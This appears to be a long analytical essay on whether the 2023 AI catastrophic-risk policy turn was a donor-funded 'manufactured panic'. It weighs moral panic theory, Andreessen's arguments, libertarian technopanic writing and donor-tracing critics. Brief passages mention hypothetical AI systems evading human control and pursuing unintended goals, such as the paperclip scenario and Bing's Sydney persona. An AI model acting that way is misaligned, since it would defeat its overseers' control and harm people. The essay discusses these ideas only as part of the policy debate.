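# Was the 2023 AI risk agenda a manufactured panic? The accelerationist accounts and the record

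## The 2023 turn and what "manufactured panic" means

In 2023 the American and British governments began to make policy on catastrophic risk from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Britain set up a taskforce to examine the most capable AI models, then hosted an international summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including China, and the European Union signed a declaration accepting that such models might cause catastrophic harm. The White House secured voluntary promises from leading AI companies to test their systems before release. President Biden then issued an executive order requiring developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the federal government.

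Much of this shift, the 2023 turn, came from concern about existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. People also worried about nearer threats, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks and weapons. Several groups have since described the episode as a panic that donors funded and companies exploited. These groups include accelerationists, who think companies should develop AI as fast as possible with few legal limits, as well as libertarian writers, critics who trace donations, and officials of the second Trump administration.

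The same few organisations recur in nearly all these accounts. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that seeks to do the most good per dollar or hour, and part of it prioritises existential risk. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, has close ties to that movement and is the largest donor to work on AI risk. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, a former journalist. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, helped found the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology. In 2023 the institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. The same year, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research and advocacy nonprofit that has received grants from Open Philanthropy, published a one-sentence statement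 that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Heads of the leading AI companies and many academic researchers signed it.

The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German liberal think tank with no stake in the American quarrel, gives a compact version of the retelling in *The Discourse on Existential Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. It holds that the discussion "did not arise organically" and that a well-funded network close to EA did much to shape it. The foundation names Moskovitz, Tallinn and the convicted cryptocurrency founder Sam Bankman-Fried as the billionaires behind the network. It adds that public panic often fails to match the state of the technology and distracts from present problems such as algorithmic bias and data privacy. However, its example of political influence is California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, which does little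 to explain why London and Washington acted in 2023. Like most versions of the story, the passage also fails to separate its judgement of the threat from its judgement of the funding.

### Moral panic in sociology

The word "panic" has an older technical use. Cohen (1972), in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics*, studied the British reaction to scuffles between two youth groups, the Mods and the Rockers, at English seaside towns in the 1960s. In Cohen's account, a condition, episode or group comes to be seen as a threat to society's values. The mass media stereotype it, "editors, bishops, politicians and other right-thinking people" take moral positions against it, and accredited experts offer diagnoses and remedies. The trouble then fades or gets worse. A panic may lead to new laws or leave only a memory. Cohen calls the people who come to represent the threat "folk devils".

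*Moral Panic Analysis* (Critcher, 2008) identifies four kinds of actor in this process: the media, campaigners (whom sociologists call moral entrepreneurs), the authorities with power to act, and the public, on whose behalf the others speak. Journalists can contribute without conspiring, because ordinary news reporting exaggerates what happened, predicts worse to come and turns a word such as "Mod" into a symbol of menace.

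Cohen explained in an introduction to the 2002 edition that calling something a panic implies exaggeration, either of the thing itself or of its importance compared with more serious problems. The thing can still be real. The Naumann Foundation argues both that the fear exceeds what the technology justifies and that it draws attention away from bias and privacy. These claims need different evidence, because existential risk could be real and still receive too large a share of attention, or be negligible without having caused anyone to neglect bias.

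A second, American tradition offers something closer to a checklist. In *Moral Panics* (2009, first published in 1994), Goode and Ben-Yehuda define a moral panic as a scare about a threat, real or supposed, from deviants whom people blame for endangering a society's way of life. Critcher sets out their five criteria. Concern about a group's behaviour must rise, as shown by polls, press coverage or lobbying. There must be hostility towards that group. At least a substantial part of society must agree that the threat is real and serious. The concern must be disproportionate to the objective harm. The episode must also be volatile, flaring up and subsiding quickly.

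The 2023 turn fits parts of this list badly. Hostility needs a target, and Goode (2008), in *Moral Panics and Disproportionality*, finds it hard to imagine a moral panic without a folk devil. The fear of 2023 was mainly of a technology. The companies building it would be unusual folk devils, because Cohen held that a suitable enemy is a soft target with little power. He used this point to explain why the outcry over the police handling of Stephen Lawrence's murder never became a full moral panic about the police. Cohen also did not count the British alarm over mad cow disease as a moral panic, because people argued about it chiefly as a technical risk. Much of the argument about AI also looks like an argument about technical risk.

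Agreement was also partial. Accelerationists, who had their own money and audiences, disputed the alarm at the time. Garland (2008), in *On the concept of moral panic*, suggests that episodes in which the accused can answer back are closer to culture wars than to classic moral panics. As for volatility, Cohen called a permanent moral panic an oxymoron, yet Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, describe an alarm about AI that was still growing in November 2026. They include opposition to data centres as well as fear of extinction, so their account is weak evidence that the particular fear of 2023 has lasted.

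Critcher treats the models as ideal types, a way to begin an analysis, so someone who thinks the fear was baseless could accept a poor fit on two or three criteria. But their argument still requires the fear to have been disproportionate, and Goode and Ben-Yehuda themselves say that the concept of moral panic rests on disproportion.

### Why disproportion cannot be read off the reaction

Calling a reaction disproportionate means comparing it with the threat, and someone has to measure the threat. In Cohen's easy case, if about 200 people a year make fraudulent asylum claims, a newspaper that describes a country flooded with bogus asylum seekers is exaggerating. Goode's case, the American alarm over LSD in the 1960s, takes more work but follows the same method. He could compare the alarm with the medical record and with the harm done by another drug. A 1967 report in *Science* that LSD damaged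 chromosomes became news across the country, but a careful refutation in 1971 got far less coverage. Alcohol was doing irreparable harm to unborn children and provoked no comparable outrage.

There is no such record for human extinction. The fear in 2023 was about systems nobody had yet built, and people disagreed about how likely a first occurrence was. Garland notes that disputes about proportion tend to be intractable when they concern the size of a potential threat. Cohen is a little more hopeful and says that extrapolations to the future can be scrutinised like any other claim. That seems right, but scrutinising a forecast requires examining the arguments about AI, and studying newspapers or politicians is no substitute.

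Goode offers some clues that a panic may be in progress: atrocity stories that turn out to be false, rare outcomes presented as typical, reporters who don't check their facts, and a vocabulary of plagues and scourges. These clues help identify bad journalism. They are less useful here, because someone with sound reasons to expect a catastrophe would also use alarming words, and "extinction" is an exaggeration only if extinction is not a serious possibility.

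So the label cannot serve as evidence, because anyone who calls 2023 a moral panic has already concluded that the threat was small or the case for it poor, and needs other grounds for that conclusion. Garland describes "moral panic" as an outsider's term that participants almost never apply to themselves and that conveys knowing disbelief. That disbelief can be mistaken. Garland recalls that Philip Jenkins, the author of several books on moral panics, set out to debunk the alarm over child pornography on the internet but reported that the problem was real and neglected.

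The same standard applies to sceptics who say that nobody can know anything about future AI. Goode points out that critics of the concept contradict themselves when they say that concern and threat are impossible to compare, and then say that the concern was reasonable. Likewise, if the danger is pure speculation that nobody can estimate, then the claim that governments overestimated it is also speculation.

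The alarm of 2023 included talk of extinction, while the measures governments took were largely research, testing, reporting and a summit. A critic may think the talk was wild and the measures mild, or the reverse, but the word "panic" doesn't distinguish between these views.

### Who makes a panic

Calling a panic "manufactured" adds a claim about its origins. Goode and Ben-Yehuda, again in Critcher's summary, weigh three explanations of where panics come from. In the grassroots model, a panic expresses anxiety that is already widespread among ordinary people. In the elite-engineered model, a powerful group stirs up alarm about a threat it knows is exaggerated, to draw attention away from problems it cannot or will not solve. In the interest-group model, panics start with groups in the middle of the hierarchy of power and status, such as professional bodies, campaigning organisations, religious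 groups and the police. Goode and Ben-Yehuda think elites play a marginal role, and trace the most effective panics to a combination of popular feeling and middle-class agitation.

Accounts of a manufactured panic in 2023 leave out the grassroots model and mix the elite-engineered and interest-group models. The billionaires and the charge of distraction come from the elite-engineered model, but the nonprofits, researchers and policy advisers the billionaires funded are interest groups in the textbook sense. The mixture matters because the models differ on sincerity. An elite that engineers a panic doesn't believe the threat is as serious as it claims, whereas interest-group campaigners and their donors may believe everything the campaigners say. Evidence that billionaires funded the campaigners is therefore not evidence that either group was insincere.

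Luccioni and LaCroix argue instead that the chief promoters of catastrophic-risk narratives are the chief executives, chief scientists and major investors of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, for whom a warning that the product could destroy civilisation also advertises its power. They call this an inversion of Cohen's model, in which the alarm normally comes from outside the group that people fear. There is at least one precedent in research by Angela McRobbie and Sarah Thornton, cited by Garland, on record producers in the Acid House scene who tried to provoke a moral panic about Ecstasy at raves because the outrage was free publicity. That case shows the tactic is possible but doesn't establish whether AI companies used it, and many people outside the companies were also giving warnings.

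### Three claims in one phrase

Cohen noticed that when two ways of estimating a risk give opposite answers, the argument shifts from the risk to the authority of the people making the estimates, and then to their character and whether they have a right to speak on it. That shift happened early in the dispute over 2023, which is one reason to separate the three claims that "manufactured panic" combines.

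- The error claim: the fear of 2023 had no adequate evidence behind it.
- The money claim: governments would not have turned without donors' spending.
- The interest claim: those who spread the fear stood to gain from it.

Any one of the three claims can be true without the other two. Drunk driving was killing roughly 16,000 people a year on American roads, according to an official estimate that Goode and Ben-Yehuda quote. If a rich, bereaved parent paid for a campaign against it, and the legislature would have done nothing otherwise, the money claim would be true of that campaign, though the hazard would be real and the donor would gain nothing. If voters would have forced the law through anyway, and insurance companies joined the campaign to reduce their payouts, only the interest claim would be true. The Mods and Rockers panic is an example of the error claim alone. Garland describes it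 as apparently spontaneous, the work of local people and local anxieties. It helped newspapers sell copies, but the residents who were frightened had no obvious way to profit from it, and no donor had paid them.

The error claim depends on what people could know in 2023 about what the models of the time could do, how fast they had been improving, how good the arguments for loss of control were, and what qualified researchers thought of those arguments. Later events are only indirect evidence about it. In 1976 American officials feared a swine flu pandemic and had a quarter of the population inoculated before they abandoned the programme as unnecessary. Goode and Ben-Yehuda list the episode among exaggerated fears, and the pandemic did not arrive, but whether the officials blundered depends on what virologists could tell them that year. The same problem arises with AI, except that the outcome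 is still unknown. Progress since 2023 can show whether the people who gave warnings understood where the technology was going, but it can't change what evidence officials had at the time. Whether that evidence was "adequate" also depends on what it was meant to justify, since a government needs less evidence to set up a taskforce than to ban a technology.

Grant records are necessary to support the money claim but far from sufficient, because they show only who paid whom. The claim is about what would have happened without the payments, so it matters a good deal whether the grants came before or after officials became interested, and whether something else, such as the release of a startling new model, came in between. Evidence that funded advisers wrote provisions nobody else had asked for would strengthen the claim. It would be weaker if researchers who took no donor's money, or voters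 whom no campaign had reached, had the same fears. The total amount given is less informative than one might expect, since a small grant can put one person in the right office and a large one can be spent on conferences with little effect.

The interest claim is the easiest to support, but also the easiest to overrate. Almost everyone with a public position on AI has a stake in it, including the critics, and people with a stake can still be sincere and right. In Bruce Yandle's model of "Baptists and bootleggers", sincere moralists and hidden profiteers support the same regulation. People's conduct is better evidence: whether they held their views before they could gain from them, whether they backed rules that would have cost them money, and whether their public statements matched what they asked of legislators in private.

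## Andreessen and the libertarian writers: a moral panic with profiteers behind it

Marc Andreessen gave the panic story its best-known form before most of the 2023 turn had happened. He had helped create Mosaic, the web browser that became the basis of Netscape, and later co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, usually called a16z. On 6 June 2023, a week after the Center for AI Safety released its one-sentence statement on extinction, the firm published his long essay *Why AI Will Save the World* on its website. In it, Andreessen (2023) argued that "hysterical fear and paranoia" ran through the public conversation about AI. He thought that sincere believers and opportunists were both feeding the fear, and that the opportunists would get the laws they wanted.

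Later that month Andreessen explained why he had written it in Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI and How You Change the World*, a conversation with the technology analyst Ben Thompson. He said people could hold whatever opinions they liked, but "the hysterical freakout has arrived in Washington", and in Brussels too, and he felt he couldn't let that continue. He was predicting what frightened governments would do, since the White House had not yet announced the companies' voluntary promises, and the executive order and the Bletchley summit were months away.

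### The argument of June 2023

Andreessen starts with the benefits of AI. He writes that smarter people do better on almost every outcome social scientists measure, and that AI will let everyone draw on more intelligence than they were born with. He predicts that every child will have an endlessly patient tutor and every scientist an assistant. If he is right, the fear of AI needs an explanation.

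Andreessen begins by arguing that every technology that mattered, from electric lighting to the internet, set off a moral panic, "a social contagion" that persuades people the new thing will destroy society or the world. As evidence, he cites Pessimists Archive, a project that collects old alarms about new inventions. He grants that many technologies have done harm and that a panic may start from a legitimate concern, but he says the panic inflates the concern until people can no longer deal with it sensibly. This is close to Cohen's use of "moral panic", in which the thing people fear can be real.

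Andreessen then asks who gains, and applies the model of Baptists and bootleggers to AI. In his account, the Baptists sincerely believe that only new laws can prevent disaster. The bootleggers are chief executives who want the government to protect a cartel of approved companies from startups and open-source software. He adds that some apparent Baptists are bootleggers too, because universities, think tanks and activist groups pay them to attack AI. The Baptists' public arguments help the bootleggers get the rules they want, and the result is regulatory capture.

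Andreessen then says that impugning people's motives isn't enough, and turns to the merits of their argument. He describes AI as "math – code – computers", which people build, own and control. He argues that it never went through the evolution that gave animals their drives, that it wants nothing because it is not alive, and that it will no more come to life than a toaster will. He also calls the fear unscientific, because those who hold it have not said what observation would refute it.

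He then returns to motives. He says that people who build AI and also warn about it are professing guilt to claim credit for its importance, a charge John von Neumann made about Robert Oppenheimer and the atomic bomb. People who study AI risk for a living, he writes, "are paid to be doomers". He calls the movement a millenarian cult that expects a catastrophe to sweep away the present world and reward the faithful.

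In the rest of the essay, Andreessen rejects fears that AI will ruin society with harmful content, destroy jobs or widen inequality. He thinks the greatest risk is that China wins the AI race. He accepts that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments, and proposes to counter them with existing criminal law and defensive AI. This concession matters for judging 2023, because AI-assisted cyberattacks and weapons were among the dangers that governments set out to study that year. His main target was a ban on AI development, in some versions backed by military force, and neither the British nor the US government adopted anything like it.

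### Yandle's bootleggers

Andreessen credits the pattern to "economists". Bruce Yandle, the economist who named it, was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission when he wrote about it in 1983. *Bootleggers and Baptists* tries to explain what puzzled him in the 1970s, when he reviewed proposed federal regulations. He had expected companies to oppose costly rules, but some of their representatives feared he would succeed in eliminating the rules. He concluded that a carefully built rule can protect a firm from competition while the public believes it serves everyone.

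His example was the laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobby for them on moral grounds. Bootleggers support them because the closures remove legal competition for a day, and regulators are content because the laws are easy to administer. Andreessen uses national Prohibition in the 1920s instead, which changes the argument little.

Sixteen years later, Yandle stated the conditions more exactly in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*. Lasting regulation of this sort appears when both groups demand it. The bootleggers expect to profit from the restriction and spend some of the expected profit on politics. Neither moral appeals nor campaign money is enough alone. The details of the rule also matter. A bootlegger wants Sunday sales banned but not Sunday drinking, because a ban on drinking would ruin his trade. In 1977 Congress required all new coal-fired power plants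 to install expensive scrubbers to clean their smoke, even if they burned clean coal. Most environmental groups celebrated, and so did the producers of dirty eastern coal, who would otherwise have lost customers to cleaner western coal.

The model can't be used to judge whether the Baptists are right. Andreessen accepts this, and says that bootleggers use Baptists as cover "even when the Baptists are right". So if he has found bootleggers, that supports the interest claim but not the error claim. In 1974, for example, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland correctly warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer. DuPont, the largest producer, fought early restrictions, then supported international limits in 1986, when it stood to gain from selling the substitutes.

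Andreessen applies Yandle's model to salaried researchers, whom it fits poorly. Yandle's bootlegger makes money from the restriction, whereas a researcher draws a salary for studying a danger and would usually draw it whether or not Congress passed a law. Researchers still have some interest in regulation, since a rule requiring outside safety tests would create work for people who can run them. Yandle did describe bootleggers who turned up "in Baptist costumes", such as the corn growers who used Earth Day in 1998 to defend the subsidy for corn-based ethanol, but they had a product to sell. The people Andreessen links to as paid attackers of AI include researchers at Stanford University. The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, in margin notes on a copy of Andreessen's essay, followed that link and found people already employed at Stanford who had reported many benefits of AI alongside some causes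 for concern. If a salary is enough to make someone a bootlegger, then the economists whom think tanks pay to warn about regulation are bootleggers too.

Chief executives fit the model much better. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the Senate in May 2023 that the government should license the most capable models. A licensing scheme could well have favoured companies that already had lawyers and safety staff, but Congress did not enact one. Yandle lists clues to look for in a regulation's text, including grandfather clauses and tougher requirements for newcomers than for established firms. President Biden's executive order instead placed its reporting duty on developers of the largest models, in practice the richest companies, and spared startups with smaller ones. The order created no cartel, though someone who shares Andreessen's view can still predict that later laws will turn reporting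 duties into licensing.

Andreessen's modern example is the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 banking reform that followed the financial crisis. Reformers wanted to break up the banks that were "too big to fail", he says, but the big banks co-opted the bill and are now "much, much larger". The largest American banks did grow, but some of the biggest mergers came in 2008, before the act, when JPMorgan Chase bought Bear Stearns and Washington Mutual, and Wells Fargo agreed to buy Wachovia. The act also set heavier capital and supervision requirements for the biggest banks, which lobbied against many of its provisions. Compliance costs tend to weigh most on small firms, which is a fair general worry about regulating AI. But the big banks' growth after 2010 is weak evidence that the act caused their growth, and weaker evidence that they had planned it.

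### A list of false alarms

A simpler flaw in the appeal to history is that it leaves out the many warnings that proved correct. Jacobs asks in another margin note whether anyone has ever correctly predicted harm from a technology and, if so, where those people are in Pessimists Archive. In 1925, for example, the physiologist Yandell Henderson and the physician Alice Hamilton warned that lead in petrol would poison the public. The United States did not finish removing it from fuel for road cars until 1996.

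Estimating how often such warnings fail requires collecting the sound ones as well, and then asking which of them resemble the warnings about AI. A newspaper's claim that bicycles would ruin young women's health is weak evidence about a warning from people who built the technology. Even a high failure rate would support only a general suspicion of alarms, and governments reasonably act on some dangers that will probably not occur.

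Andreessen says the present panic is "not even the first for AI", and links to an article about Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics. Wiener wrote in 1960 that if people used machines too fast to interrupt, they had better be sure the purpose they put into the machine was the one they really wanted. That warning does not seem to have been proven false by 2023. A lack of correct predictions is also weaker evidence against extinction than against any other danger, because nobody would be left to record a correct one.

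### Code that wants nothing

Andreessen addresses the error claim directly in one part of the essay, where he says that AI wants nothing. He expanded on this for Stratechery, saying that billions of years of conflict wired living things for fighting and domination, while a machine "has what we design into it".

This may be right about the drive to dominate, but engineers train a large language model by adjusting billions of numbers until its output scores well, rather than designing its behaviour line by line, and the model can end up with habits nobody intended. Thompson mentioned one example, his own strange encounter with Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's early Bing chatbot. Andreessen laughed and moved on to a joke about a monster that people use for writing emails.

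The argument that AI could cause human extinction also does not depend on the machine being alive or hostile. In the best-known version, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed in *Superintelligence* (2014), a very capable system has the goal of making paperclips and harms people only because they are in the way or made of useful atoms. Andreessen thinks this story contradicts itself, because a system clever enough to evade every human control would be too clever to care only about paperclips. He adds that anyone can already have a good argument about ethics with a chatbot.

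Thompson objected that Andreessen also separates intelligence from goals, since he expects machines to be extremely intelligent in one respect but to have no will or drive of their own. Andreessen answered that his opponents' theory reminded him of the Marxist idea of false consciousness, which doesn't address the objection. If high intelligence need not produce ambition, it is not clear why it must produce good sense about what is worth wanting, and a system that can discuss ethics well may still not act on its conclusions. The toaster comparison therefore settles very little, though none of this proves the paperclip story plausible.

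When Thompson asked what would change his mind, Andreessen said he would worry if an AI "wakes up one day" and does devious things of its own choosing, such as hiring a hitman to kill him. The danger would already have arrived by then, so his test isn't much use to a government deciding what to do beforehand.

### Guilt, salaries and cults

Andreessen's explanations of motive cover almost everyone who could warn about AI. He calls people who earn money from studying the risk bootleggers, says those who built the technology are boasting, and assigns everyone else to a cult. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about AI's dangers, and Andreessen links to the news of his departure. Leaving a well-paid job would ordinarily count as some evidence of sincerity, but under Andreessen's explanations it only moves Hinton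 from one discreditable group to another. This makes his account of why doomers believe their hypothesis impossible to refute, which is also his complaint about the hypothesis itself.

Andreessen bases the cult comparison on Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism, inserting AI terms in square brackets. The comparison has some basis. He also links to a critical memoir by a former researcher in the Bay Area groups that worked on AI risk, and such accounts are serious evidence about how those groups treated people, though poor evidence about AI itself. The same definition could be adapted to fit his own views, since in the same essay he expects AI to help cure all diseases and reach the stars, and describes the replacement of all human labour as a path to a "material utopia". Thompson also noticed this and suggested that the disagreement was about upside versus downside. Andreessen replied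 that he expected progress to come a step at a time.

Andreessen says in the essay that the field had recently changed its name from "AI safety", the term used by people who feared extinction, to "AI alignment", the term used by people worried about social harms such as hate speech. This is nearly the reverse of what happened. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that had warned about extinction for years, was writing about "aligning" superintelligence with human interests by 2014. "AI safety" was often the broader term. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, dealt largely with accidents of the kind a cleaning robot might cause. Even Andreessen's link for aligning AI with human values leads to the Future of Life Institute, which worries about extreme risks. He is right that some people who feared extinction disliked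 companies using "alignment" to mean how politely a chatbot behaved, and half-jokingly proposed "notkilleveryoneism" instead.

The mistake lets Andreessen present the fear of extinction and the campaign against online hate speech as branches of one movement, and so bring the anger from fights over social media into a dispute about losing control of AI. But many critics of biased algorithms were hostile to talk of extinction.

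### Technopanics, precaution and e/acc

Libertarian writers had made much of this argument a decade earlier, without the claim about a cult. Adam Thierer, then at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, published *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* in 2013. He defined a technopanic as an intense public, political and academic reaction to a new technology, especially one that young people use. He traced fears about such things as online predators and a "digital Pearl Harbor" to nostalgia, the gap between generations, the market for bad news, the attitudes of intellectuals, and companies or interest groups that gain when people are afraid. Most of these causes need no conspiracy or large donor, so his version supports the money claim less than the later ones do.

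Thierer mainly attacks the precautionary principle, the idea that innovators should hold back a technology until they can show it is safe. He objects that nobody can prove the absence of a hypothetical harm, and that societies learn to handle technology by using it and correcting their mistakes. The losses from a ban are also hard to see, because nobody can point to the medicine or business that never existed. He prefers "permissionless innovation", under which people may try new things by default and the law deals with harms as they appear. By June 2023 he had moved to the R Street Institute, another free-market think tank. That month he applied the same reasoning to AI and warned that schemes for controlling it worldwide would create grave dangers of their own.

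This is a better argument than the one about toasters, because it doesn't require the fear to be silly. But it holds only if society can survive its mistakes and correct them. Thierer himself leaves room for precaution where a grave harm is likely and irreversible. Extinction is irreversible, so the dispute is about how likely it is and how soon it might come, and the word "technopanic" doesn't help anyone estimate either. The measures of 2023 also fell well short of the principle he attacks, because a duty to report test results does not require a company to prove its model safe before selling it.

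Andreessen took up the attack on precaution in harsher language. In July 2023 he was still repeating the bootlegger argument, on a podcast that his own firm sponsors, as Fortune (2023) reported. By 16 October, when he published the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", he was describing ideas as the enemy. The manifesto, which runs to 5,221 words by the count in Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023), lists "existential risk", sustainability and the precautionary principle among the names of a long "demoralization campaign" against technology. Andreessen also writes that slowing AI will cause deaths that it could have prevented, and calls such deaths a form of murder. Delay does have victims, but that alone cannot settle the question, because people who expect a catastrophe are also worried about deaths. And by extending his accusation to sixty years of environmental and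 ethical thought, Andreessen leaves little of the specific claim that someone manufactured a panic about AI in 2023.

Andreessen's manifesto names as "patron saints" two pseudonymous accounts that promoted effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that began on Twitter in 2022 and whose name mocks effective altruism. Its best-known founder posted as Beff Jezos until *Forbes* identified him in December 2023 as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google and had since founded a company to build AI hardware. The founders argued from thermodynamics that life and intelligence spread by using ever more energy, and that people should help this process along. They did not much mind whether intelligence remained biological. Some of Andreessen's allies therefore looked forward to machines as a new form of life, while he assured readers that machines were no more alive than appliances.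 He and these allies agreed in opposing anyone who wanted to slow AI down.

### The meetings with Biden's officials

In 2024 the government became a new villain in the story. In July, Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz published "The Little Tech Agenda". They said bad government policy had become the greatest threat to startups, and promised to back politicians of either party who supported startups. Soon afterwards they endorsed Donald Trump. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, a hostile opinion piece of June 2026, quotes at length from the podcast in which they explained the choice. Horowitz said they had met Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, and Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary. He complained that people in the inner White House thought they knew "that startups aren't going to be important" and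 that only a few companies would be able to field big models.

By December Andreessen's account was much more dramatic. In The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*, he told the journalist Bari Weiss that his meetings with the administration that year were "absolutely horrifying". According to TechCrunch (2024), he came away believing that officials wanted to let only a couple of cooperative companies thrive under government control. He said officials had told him and his colleagues "flat out" not to fund AI startups. When he objected that the mathematics of AI was already public, he said, they replied that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War and could do the same again.

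Horowitz's version in July describes a forecast, right or wrong, that only a few firms could afford the largest models, while Andreessen's in December describes a plan to forbid other firms from building them. The two men may have had different conversations in mind, or Andreessen may have withheld the most serious claim until December. A pessimistic remark about the cost of competing may also have become a threat as he retold it. As TechCrunch pointed out, nobody outside the meetings knew whom he had met or how those people remembered the discussions.

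Sullivan gave a partial answer in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), saying that a conversation he had with Andreessen had a very different tone. According to TechCrunch's *Sam Altman disputes Marc Andreessen's description of AI meetings with Biden administration*, Altman, whose company would presumably have been among the favoured few, said he had been in meetings with the administration and other companies but had heard no such plan. Neither man is a neutral witness or could speak for every meeting.

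The administration's public conduct makes a settled plan to reduce the field to two or three companies unlikely. In January 2024 the White House (2024) held a listening session on competition in AI, with staff from the National Security Council, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, and said it would apply antitrust law to new industries. That July the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of Raimondo's department, advised against restricting open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, until there was better evidence of danger. An administration with such a plan would have had good reason to restrict them. Officials do sometimes say things in private that their departments never adopt, so the public record cannot show that nobody said the words.

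Andreessen's earlier account is different again. In July 2023 he told the podcaster Joe Rogan, as Fortune (2023) reported, that officials were "very much hating the tech companies" until someone mentioned China, and then the conversation changed direction. He was describing hostility to the industry, including the large firms that were supposed to become the government's partners. This doesn't contradict his later story, because the meetings he found horrifying took place the following year, but nothing in it suggests a cartel.

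The story resurfaced in March 2026, when David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, replied "True" to a clip of the interview and added that Biden's AI staff had gone on to work for Anthropic. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative advocacy site, reported that his post had nearly 60 million views. Where officials later worked can raise a fair question about their interests, but it is not evidence of what they said to Andreessen. Even if Andreessen's account is accurate in every detail, it concerns 2024, so it would show that some officials wanted a concentrated industry but not why the government had taken up catastrophic risk in 2023.

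### The firm's own stake

Andreessen ends the June essay by saying that he and his firm are "thrilled to back" as many AI builders as they can. By the end of 2024, the firm's investments included Elon Musk's xAI, the French company Mistral and Character.AI, according to TechCrunch. Andreessen has also sat on Meta's board for years, as Techdirt notes, which fits poorly with his speaking for small companies against big ones. At the start of their interview, Thompson told him that he was wary of inviting venture capitalists because they tend to talk up their own investments. Andreessen joked that Thompson's other guests never did that.

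All this would make Andreessen a bootlegger by the rule he applies to researchers. But the rule is a bad one, and it would be unfair to use it on him. He defended technology against its critics long before the AI boom, which is some evidence that he means what he says, and his arguments about precaution or open source would be just as good or bad if he owned no shares. A researcher on a grant has to be treated the same way. Andreessen's partner Martin Casado was more direct about the problem. Fortune (2024) reported that Casado, discussing the fight over California's SB 1047 at a conference, said that as a venture capitalist "clearly I've got a bias", and that he should have been one voice in the debate but had ended up driving it.

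The firm's statements to governments are a better test than its investments. In late 2023 a16z told the British Parliament that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of AI models being black boxes, whose reasoning nobody can follow. Andreessen and Horowitz signed a letter to President Biden that made the same claim. The claim was false, as Casado and another signatory, the programmer John Carmack, later admitted. Carmack said he had not proofread the letter. The error was large and suited the firm, which is the kind of thing Andreessen had told his readers to watch for in others.

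Andreessen's conduct since the change of government is harder to interpret. CSIS's *Beyond P(doom)* mentions that he now advises Trump as a member of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. According to Techdirt, the administration made Anthropic switch off two of its models in June 2026 and had OpenAI limit the release of another, going further than Biden ever had. Techdirt's writer could find no public objection from Andreessen or Horowitz, although Andreessen had described the mere prospect of such control as horrifying in 2024. An adviser may prefer to object in private, so the silence proves little about what he believes.

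## Weiss-Blatt and the writers who trace the donors

Andreessen claimed that researchers warn about AI because they are paid to, but he did little to show who pays them. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes a newsletter called "AI Panic", has spent years tracing the funders. Her longer articles appear on Techdirt, the technology blog that also ran the hostile piece about Andreessen's politics. In *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, a review of a documentary about AI, Weiss-Blatt (2026) objected that the film presents the campaigner Tristan Harris as a moderate, although his organisation, the Center for Humane Technology, took $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute. Much of her work since late 2023 similarly traces people who warn about AI to the grants behind them.

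Weiss-Blatt started from a different position than Andreessen. In November 2022, about a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, she wrote that AI art tools would make propaganda and fake sexual images easy to produce, and that "guardrails are needed now". She accepts that AI causes harm through deepfakes, bias and security flaws, and complains that talk of extinction distracts from them.

### From headlines to donors

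Weiss-Blatt at first attributed the panic mainly to the press and hardly at all to donors. In March 2023 she borrowed an academic list of ten ways in which journalists describe AI, from "Gate to Heaven" to "Frankenstein's Monster", and wrote that the alarming stories about chatbots followed old habits of the press. In *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, published by Techdirt on 14 April, she blamed the mass media for making "AI Doomerism" mainstream. Tabloid headlines about psycho chatbots amused her, but she was dismayed to find what she considered the same scaremongering in The New York Times and TIME.

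She then named the people she held responsible. Sam Altman was "Exhibit A" for what she called AI panic marketing, a tactic that Luccioni and LaCroix also attribute to the companies. She thought he aimed it at investors and recruits. She thought worse of Harris and of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and had called in TIME for a worldwide shutdown of large AI training runs. Altman at least had software to sell, she wrote, whereas their product was the panic itself. She mentioned that Elon Musk was by far the largest donor to the Future of Life Institute, but only as background to its letter asking for a pause.

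Weiss-Blatt focused more on funding twelve days later, when she reviewed Harris's talk "The AI Dilemma". In *The AI Dilemma’s Panic-as-a-Business* (2023), a note on her own blog, she summed up her objections as monstrous AI, dubious survey statistics and distraction from the real issues. The survey had asked AI researchers about the chance of extinction. She also listed the funders of AI Impacts, the group that ran it, and compared the group to an anti-vaccine activist researching vaccine safety. Her list included Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund, although it had promised money and collapsed before paying.

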